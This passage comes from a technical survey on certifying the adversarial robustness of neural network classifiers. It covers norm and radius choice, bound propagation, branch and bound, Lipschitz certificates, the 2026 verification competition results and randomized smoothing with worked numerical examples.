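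Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it shows that the model's answer stays constant over balls in which the right answer varies. If the 88% is representative, no model could have a certificate at 0.4 that is correct throughout the ball for more than about 12% of digits. That estimate rests on only 50 images, but a single image in the ball with a different right answer is enough to rule out such a certificate for that digit.

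Training for robustness made the problem worse. An undefended network assigned the new label to 33% of the images at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, while a network trained against attacks at 0.3 assigned it to none. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these examples than the undefended one, so a modest training radius reduces the problem relative to a larger one but does not remove it.

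Some developers try to choose a safe radius by measuring the distance between the nearest images of different classes in a dataset. This can show that a radius is too large, but not that it is small enough, because the dataset may contain no images near the true boundary between classes. For example, MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the digits they had altered. They also prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer than images of other classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify any image correctly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

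The digit results don't carry over directly to photographs at the usual radii, which are much smaller. But those radii can't be made much larger before a change within them can alter what people see in the image. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, a valid ImageNet class. In other studies they cite, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. The usual 8/255 is half the smallest of these figures, but some researchers have tried to train models to be robust at 32/255.

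### Counterexamples that people would accept

Ambiguous images also cause false alarms. If a handwritten 0 could pass for a 6, a verifier may find a slightly altered version that the network classifies as a 6. This violates local robustness, but a person might consider either answer reasonable.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won VNN-COMP 2026, on three digit networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They took the L-infinity radii from the competition, using 0.03 and 0.05 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. In place of human experts, they used 9 other classifiers for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of them chose. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if the tested network's answer was among the accepted labels.

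Across all the networks, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. Afzal and colleagues also checked the results for one digit network and one photograph network by eye, and found higher rates. Their counts give 79 of 695 for digits (11.4%, although the paper states 12.86%) and 35 of 615 for photographs (5.7%). The classifiers were therefore an imperfect substitute for people, and the check by eye depended on the researchers' judgement.

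At such small radii, the likely cause is often an ambiguous original image, and shrinking the ball would not help with that. Afzal and colleagues instead modified the output property, so their verifier looks only for image changes that produce a label the other classifiers do not accept for the original image. On the digit network they had checked by eye, this reduced false positives to 22 of 682, or 3.2%, and raised the number of certified images from 294 to 307.

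The relaxed certificate guarantees less, because the prediction may now move between accepted labels. That is harmless if someone only wants to know whether the network makes clearly wrong predictions, but it matters if a 0 and a 6 trigger different actions.

### A different width for each feature

An L-infinity ball gives every feature the same width. This is at least meaningful for pixels, which share one brightness scale, but it makes little sense for a network whose inputs include a speed in metres per second and an angle in degrees. A box with a separate interval for each feature, lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ, solves this.

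Existing verification methods can handle boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the verifier's task as proving that a function is positive everywhere in a box (a hyper-rectangle). If that function is the margin, the proof establishes local robustness over the box.

For the linear classifier at (1, 1), lowering x₁ by a and x₂ by b reduces the margin of 2 by 3a + 4b. If a and b have the same limit, it must be below 2/7 ≈ 0.29. If x₂ comes from a sensor with an error of at most 0.12, the certificate can allow x₁ to fall by 0.5, since 1.5 + 0.48 = 1.98, which is below 2. Raising either feature only increases the margin, so the intervals can extend upwards as far as valid values go. A symmetric ball can't extend further upwards than downwards, because the most damaging direction limits its radius in every direction. *RANCER Non Axis Aligned Anisotropic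 Certification With Randomized Smoothing* (2023) makes the same criticism of certificates with equal radii in all directions, which ignore other safe regions around the input.

Ladner and colleagues describe several competition benchmarks whose boxes come from the application. One varies between 2 and 16 inputs, by 5% to 40%, of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. For another, which uses sentences for chatbots, the proposers generate rewordings that keep the meaning, convert each to a list of 30 numbers and take the smallest box that contains them all. A third bounds the values each pixel takes as a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

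These boxes also contain combinations of pixel values that never occur together, such as one pixel as seen from one camera position and its neighbour as seen from another. A proof for the box still covers the real changes inside it, but a counterexample may be an image that could never occur.

A developer can ask for the largest box that a network supports instead of specifying one, but the answer depends on what "largest" means. A box with a huge volume can be so narrow in one feature that a tiny error in that feature falls outside it. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* that most existing methods maximize volume. They also prove that no algorithm that works by querying a verifier can efficiently find the box of greatest volume, even if the queries themselves take no time.

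They propose a different measure, the apothem, named after the distance from the centre of a regular polygon to the middle of a side. Their method finds the best box by this measure, and the number of verifier calls it needs grows in proportion to the diameter of the input domain. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long as in existing work.

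A companion paper, *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026), also computes an outer box, beyond which the prediction is guaranteed to change. It calls this a "complete" certification, which is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier. The inner and outer boxes together limit where the prediction can first change. The search is much easier for symmetric L-infinity balls, and the number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically.

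The largest box describes the perturbations the network tolerates, which may not match those its sensors or attackers will produce. A developer who already knows the required widths should run the verifier on that box directly. If the required box doesn't fit inside one computed box, the network may still be robust on it, because an input can have many boxes that can't be enlarged, and the required one may fit inside another.

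### How to defend a chosen radius

The following steps use the example of a camera that supplies 32 by 32 colour images. Its repeated pictures of a still scene show independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a level.

1. State what causes the changes and measure it. For the camera, the cause is sensor noise, and the measurement is half a level per number. If the certificate is meant to stop an attacker, the radius needs evidence about what that attacker can do, and camera noise provides none.

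2. Choose the shape that fits the cause. A separate error limit for each feature calls for a box, or an L-infinity ball if the limits are equal. A limit on the combined size of the changes calls for L2.

3. Calculate the radius and state how often real changes will exceed it. An L-infinity radius of 2/255 is four standard deviations here. With 3,072 numbers per picture, at least one exceeds it in about 18% of pictures. At 3/255, this happens in fewer than one picture in 100,000. In L2, the noise has a size of about 28/255, so the usual 36/255 would cover it. Record the radius in the units that the network receives after preprocessing.

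4. Look for label changes inside the set. One group of people should edit sample images as far as the limit allows, and another should label them without knowing which are altered. An automated search alone isn't enough, since the program of Tramèr and colleagues changed the label of 37% of digits at radius 0.4 and a person with an editor changed 88%. As with any attack, finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there.

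5. If step 4 finds label changes at the radius that step 3 requires, don't certify that ball. No classifier can be correct throughout it. A box that excludes unrealistic changes may solve the problem, or the certificate may allow several labels where the application can tolerate them.

6. Fix the radius before running the verifier, so that the results can't influence it. Reporting the standard benchmark radii as well allows comparison with other work. If the system will abstain on uncertified inputs, also report results at twice the radius, to allow for degradation attacks.

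7. State what the certificate covers in other norms. The L-infinity certificate at 3/255 covers an L2 radius of only 3/255, or 0.012. It therefore doesn't cover a single faulty pixel that is wrong by four levels.

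## Proving the property for every point in the ball

After choosing the norm and radius, the next step is to show that the margin stays positive throughout the ball. Finding the margin's exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so most methods compute a lower bound instead, a number that the margin never falls below. A positive lower bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

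The methods in this section are deterministic, so their certificates have no stated probability of error, unlike certificates based on sampling. The methods differ in how close their bounds come to the true minimum and in how long they take to run.

### Interval and linear bounds

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

The classifier predicts class A when the margin m is positive and class B when m is negative. At (1, 0), the margin is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around that point, x₁ ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4.

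Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It computes the lowest and highest value of every neuron, one layer at a time. Here x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so is x₁ + x₂. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the margin is at least 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. Because this lower bound is negative, the verdict is "unknown".

The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. The first reaches 0.2 only when x₂ = 0.4 and the second only when x₂ = −0.4, and no input has both values.

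Linear bound propagation avoids this by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of numbers. Both neurons receive positive values everywhere in the ball, so both ReLUs are active and the x₂ terms cancel in the margin, (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. Since x₁ is at least 0.6 in the ball, the margin is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which proves the property.

For a general radius ε, interval bounds give 1 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.25. The linear formula gives 1 − 2ε, which is positive up to the true radius of 0.5, where the point (0.5, 0) has a margin of zero.

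### Neurons that may be on or off

The calculation is harder when a ReLU is active in one part of the ball and inactive in another. The same network predicts B at (0, 0). B's margin is 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 1 at the centre. With a radius of 0.4, each ReLU's input z ranges from −0.8 to 0.8.

A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph of such a ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

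αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the α-CROWN method searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

B's margin falls as the ReLUs grow, so bounding it from below requires the upper lines. Each ReLU is at most (z + 0.8)/2, and the two together are at most x₁ + 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − x₁, and the lowest value of this bound over the ball is −0.2. The relaxation is tighter than interval bounds, which would give −0.6, but it is still inconclusive because its bound is negative.

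The relaxed margin is lowest at x₁ = 0.4, for example at (0.4, 0), but the real network's margin there is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls this a false alarm because only the relaxation violates the property.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem. The verifier picks an undecided ReLU and treats its active and inactive cases separately. That ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The steps for the ball around (0, 0) are as follows.

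| Part of the ball | Lower bound on B's margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −0.2 | Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ − x₂ < 0 | 0.2 | Proved |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.2 | Split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 0.2 | Proved |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.2 | Proved |

The three proved parts cover the whole ball, so the network is robust at (0, 0) with radius 0.4. Relaxation alone certifies radii below 1/3 at this point, while branch and bound reaches the true radius of 0.5.

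Splitting must end, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and becomes linear once the sign of each one's input is known. But the number of cases can double with each ReLU that is split, so 100 undecided ReLUs allow about 10^30 sign patterns. Verifiers usually need far fewer cases, because one good bound can settle many patterns at once. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

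Many researchers are now trying to visit fewer subproblems. Ren and colleagues found that bounds nearly always improve from one split to the next, so their method makes several splits at once and then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. This reduced average running time by 17% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues instead start with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, which made verification up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gain is largest when the property is false, because one real counterexample ends the search, while a true property still requires a proof for every part of the ball.

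### Exact solvers

Another approach translates the whole problem into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided ReLU gets an extra variable that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and linear inequalities tie this variable to the neuron's input and output. The solver minimizes the margin. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, work from a similar description. Both methods are complete, but Zhang and colleagues note that they don't scale to large networks.

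These solvers usually answer a yes-or-no question about one radius. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes GeoCert, which computes the true radius directly. GeoCert starts in the region around the input where the network is linear and lists the region's flat sides, ordered by distance from the input. It repeatedly crosses the nearest side and adds the sides of the region beyond to the list. When the nearest item on the list is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the true radius.

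In the example, the L2 distance from (1, 0) to the nearest neighbouring region is 0.71, and the decision boundary is 0.50 away, so GeoCert would finish in the first region. If GeoCert runs out of time on a harder problem, the distance it has reached is still a valid certified radius.

### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant K for the margin limits how fast it can change, so that |m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖. A margin of m(x) therefore can't reach zero within a distance of m(x)/K. (The Lipschitz certificate described earlier has an additional factor of √2 because its constant applies to the class scores and not to the margin itself.)

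Jordan and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard. Developers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers, which gives a valid but possibly much larger K. In the example, the result depends on the norm.

| Norm | First layer | ReLU | Second layer | K | Certified radius at (1, 0) | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
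| L2 | √2 | 1 | √2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The L2 result is exact partly because the first layer lengthens every change by the same factor, √2. Its weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. In an ordinary deep network, each layer stretches some directions much more than others, and the product of the layers' constants uses the largest stretch at every layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds its network from orthogonal matrices and other operations with a constant of 1, so the product stays at 1 however deep the network is.

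### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding exactly whether an L-infinity ball contains a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. No such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

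The theorem therefore rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but it allows verifiers that relax any one of these requirements. Interval and Lipschitz bounds are sound and fast but incomplete, while branch and bound is sound and complete but sometimes slow.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify, and a developer can train a network to be far from that case. A network with many neurons isn't necessarily hard to verify either, because only the undecided ReLUs need splitting. A smaller radius leaves fewer of them undecided, so the same network can be easy to verify at a radius of 1/255 and infeasible at 8/255.

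*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) points out that verifiers routinely stop after a set time on large models, so even a nominally complete tool returns "unknown" in some cases. One of the paper's test networks, a digit classifier, has about 230,000 ReLUs.

### The three verdicts

| Verdict | What one may say | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
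| Proved | No input in the perturbation set changes the prediction, assuming that the verifier is sound | Run a second sound verifier, or check a written proof if the tool produces one |
| Counterexample | The property is false at this radius, and the true radius is no larger than the distance to the counterexample | Confirm that the input lies in the set, then run the network on it |
| Unknown | Nothing about the network; this method failed within this time limit | Allow more time or use tighter bounds |

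Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a bare "proved" requires trusting the tool, and the verdict doesn't mean the same thing for every tool. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimization. If the outputs it finds satisfy the property, it returns the same verdict as a tool that has found a proof. Its developer acknowledges that these results are "high-confidence but unsound". Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who receives a certificate should therefore ask which method produced it.

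### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, held annually since 2020, runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, compared with eight teams in 2025. Ladner and colleagues report 3,373 problems in the main track, covering images, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and malware detection. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150. The organizers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks received 100.

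| Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. Like the best tools of 2025, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write it in two months, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

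SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the proofs on these problems needed stronger methods.

Because some benchmarks leave out easy problems, the 94% doesn't predict the success rate on a new network. The results also don't show that every proof is correct. When tools disagree, the organizers treat a "proved" verdict as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds one. SoundnessBench reduces this risk by including deliberately hidden counterexamples, and SAT ReLU does so by encoding 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks. The organizers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that others can check.

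### How training changes what can be proved

Two networks can behave identically on a ball, yet one can be easier to verify. In the ball around (1, 0), the example network has the same margin as the simpler network 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1. Interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.6 for the original network but the exact minimum, 0.2, for the simpler one, which has no x₂ terms that need to cancel.

Certified training steers a network towards such easily verified forms. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point that an attack can find. The first certified methods instead used a verifier's lower bound on the margin, which made verification easy but cost a lot of accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the best recent methods combine the two. One of them, CC-IBP, trains on

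(1 − w) × (margin under attack) + w × (interval lower bound).

For the original network at (1, 0), the worst margin under attack is 0.2 and the interval bound is −0.6, so giving the bound a weight w of 0.1 yields 0.12. Loose interval bounds work better in training than tighter relaxations, which are less smooth and so harder to optimize.

De Palma trained networks this way, adding a term that pulls their internal features towards those of a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. The table compares teachers and students on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds of verification per image.

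| Radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the two networks do almost equally well under attack, but the verifier can certify the teacher's predictions on only 1.2% of images. The teacher may be robust on far more, but these methods cannot prove it within ten minutes per image. Making the network's robustness provable lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.7 percentage points at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger one. Developers therefore need to decide whether they will certify a network before they train it.

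Checks can still time out on networks produced by certified training. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, checked with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6.58% of checks were unresolved for the network with the 66.04% certified accuracy mentioned earlier. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of checks unresolved. If every unresolved image were robust, the certified accuracies would be 72.62% for the original network and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network might therefore be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

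### Corners that Lipschitz certificates miss

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, asks whether Lipschitz certificates are limited by their simplicity or by the networks they are applied to. The first result supports the method, because any decision boundary that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce is also the boundary of some such function whose L2 certificates are exact everywhere. For example, a score equal to the distance from the boundary changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the certified radius equals the true one.

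In the second result, Leino proves that Lipschitz certification is incomplete for piecewise linear networks, even with the best possible value of K. These networks, of which ReLU networks are the main example, are made of flat pieces joined at edges. The points exactly ε from a corner in the decision boundary form a curve. The points that a Lipschitz certificate can only just certify lie where the margin equals Kε, and in a piecewise linear network they form straight segments, so the two sets of points can't match.

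Suppose a classifier predicts B when x₁ and x₂ are both negative and A otherwise, with max(x₁, x₂) as A's margin. The margin's Lipschitz constant K is 1, so the certified L2 radius at (0.9, 0.9) is 0.9. But the nearest point on the boundary of B's region is (0, 0), about 1.27 away. A check at radius 1 would therefore fail to certify the classifier, even though it is robust at that radius.

In higher dimensions, a larger share of the points that the certificate rejects can be robust. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular boundaries meet, and a cube of width ε on the opposite side of the corner. The certificate fails throughout the cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are not robust. Those points make up 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. The farthest uncertified point is √d × ε from the boundary.

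A large enough network can approximate the curve with many short segments, so the theorem doesn't put an upper limit on certified accuracy. It implies that a network needs more capacity to be certifiable than it needs to classify robustly. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

The LipNeXt results fit this account but don't test it directly. When Hu and colleagues increased the network's width from 1,024 to 4,096 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at L2 radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. But larger networks also classify unaltered images better. And although LipNeXt's activation function is piecewise linear, the network as a whole is not, because its final pooling step computes an L2 norm.

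### The best deterministic results

The table gives leading results from 2026. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 35.49% | 57.19% | Ladner and colleagues |
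| ImageNet64 | L-infinity, 1/255 | 14.12% | 28.62% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

The 35.49% at 8/255 is the best result for a ReLU network in these two sources, but De Palma notes that networks designed around a Lipschitz constant do better at that radius.

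For L2, the best network of 2025 was BRONet, with 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at 36/255. Both results relied on extra training images from a generative model. LipNeXt also used such images for CIFAR-10, where its best result at 36/255 without them was 73.2%. Its ImageNet results used no extra images but came from a network with two billion parameters, over 20 times as many as BRONet has.

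The L2 figures look better than the L-infinity ones partly because the changes they cover are small. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 36/255 is too small to cover a change of a tenth of a brightness level in every color value of every pixel. At radius 1, the best deterministic figure is 22.4%, still below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 for randomized smoothing, whose certificates have a small probability of error.

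## What randomized smoothing certifies instead

A deterministic verifier has to follow a network's calculations layer by layer, which becomes slow or imprecise as the network grows. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on noisy copies of the input, takes a vote among the outputs, and certifies the result of that vote. The size of the network then affects only how long each copy takes to process.

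Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind using tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that one can certify from the vote frequencies alone.

### The smoothed classifier

For a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c.

The noise η is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ.

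The certificate applies to g and guarantees nothing about f. Suppose f recognises a stop sign under almost any noise but answers "speed limit" in a tiny region around the original photograph. Then f misclassifies the photograph, but g classifies it correctly and can have a large certified radius, because the noisy images almost never fall in that region. In a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input by an L2 distance of about 194, whereas typical certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues offer one interpretation, that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

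The base classifier must therefore work well on very noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it for. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. With base classifiers trained on noisy images, certified accuracy was between 55.7% and 69.8%. With ordinary training it was between 10.2% and 12.8%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

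### The radius formula and the worst case

Let p_A be the probability that f chooses the top class under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x, in L2, than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

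The theorem assumes nothing about f, so its proof must cover the base classifier most vulnerable to attack. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with p_A = 0.9, and an attacker moves x in one direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst possible f returns B at the points where the move increases the probability density by the largest factor. With Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move, and it grows with that distance. The worst f therefore returns B everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, a region called a half-space.

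Since B gets 10% of the votes at x, this boundary lies 1.28σ away. An attacker who moves x that far towards the boundary centres the cloud on it and ties the vote. The formula gives the same distance.

Cohen and colleagues also use the half-space to show that no formula based on the same two probabilities can certify a radius larger than R. For any change larger than R, they construct a base classifier with those probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes.

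The formula is exact for a linear classifier. The point (1, 1) is 0.40 from the boundary of the linear classifier in the earlier sections. With σ = 0.4, that classifier predicts A for 84.1% of noisy copies of the point, and 0.4 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) gives the true distance, 0.40. If the base classifier has a curved boundary, g may be robust well beyond R.

### From votes to a certificate

The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues estimates p_A from samples.

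1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first sample would favour a class that had won there by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is a number that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

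Step 4 simplifies the formula by assuming that one other class gets all the remaining votes. The certificates remain valid, but the algorithm can miss some that the theorem supports. For example, if the top class has 45% of the votes and every other class has at most 10%, the theorem supports a radius of about 0.58σ, but the algorithm abstains.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 1.26σ, compared with 1.28σ if p_A were known to be 0.9. Sampling reduces the radius only slightly here, but it matters much more when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is still below 1.

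| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Even a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, and is therefore robust at any radius, gets a certified radius of only 3.81σ from 100,000 noisy copies. At the same σ and α, only more copies can raise this limit. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and using a million raises the limit by only about 0.5σ.

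This limit explains why certified accuracy suddenly falls to zero at some radius. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no input can have a certified radius above 0.95. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify, so Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 for their ImageNet result at radius 0.5 and σ = 1 for the one at radius 3.

### Two sources of error

First, the certificate itself can be wrong. With α = 0.001, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. Over 500 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and the chance of at least one can reach 39%.

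This changes certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, or half an image in 500. The choice of test images matters more. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images, so their certified accuracy of 49% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

False certificates matter more to someone who relies on every certificate in a set. To keep the chance of any error among 500 certificates to at most 0.001, a developer can set α to 0.000002 for each. This lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. Rerunning the algorithm and keeping the best result raises the chance of a false certificate. With α = 0.001 per run, the best of ten runs has up to a 1% chance of being false.

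The second source of error is prediction. The deployed system also has to estimate g from noisy copies of the input, and it uses fewer copies than certification does. It returns the leading class if the lead is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is again at most α. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. With σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

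A false certificate stays false, but each prediction draws new noise and so has a new chance of error. At α = 0.001, a million predictions may include up to 1,000 that differ from g, even if every certificate is true. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time.

Attackers can also force abstentions inside a valid certified radius. In the example with p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.64, a change of 0.6 in the worst direction cuts the top class's share of the votes to about 53%. The true answer of g is unchanged, but 100 votes are far too few to establish it. If the top class must keep at least 80% of the votes, so that a small vote almost always succeeds, the guaranteed radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.22. A developer who reports the larger radius should therefore also state how many copies the deployed system uses. (The theorem assumes exact arithmetic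 too, and rounding in a real program can invalidate the certificate.)

### Limits in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball. For an input of d numbers, dividing the ball's radius by √d gives a certified L-infinity radius. Three papers in 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could certify a larger L-infinity radius.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently from the same distribution in each coordinate. The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. The noise terms partly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd, so an ε of the order of σ/√d is enough to change the answer. For a general L_p norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks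 in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse than Gaussian noise at certifying an L-infinity ball, even though that ball is itself a cube. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the noise in each of the d coordinates lies between −b and b, the certified L-infinity radius is below 2b/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise distribution that guarantees a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the coordinates. They conclude that Gaussian noise, which certifies an L-infinity radius equal to its L2 radius divided by √d, is almost optimal.

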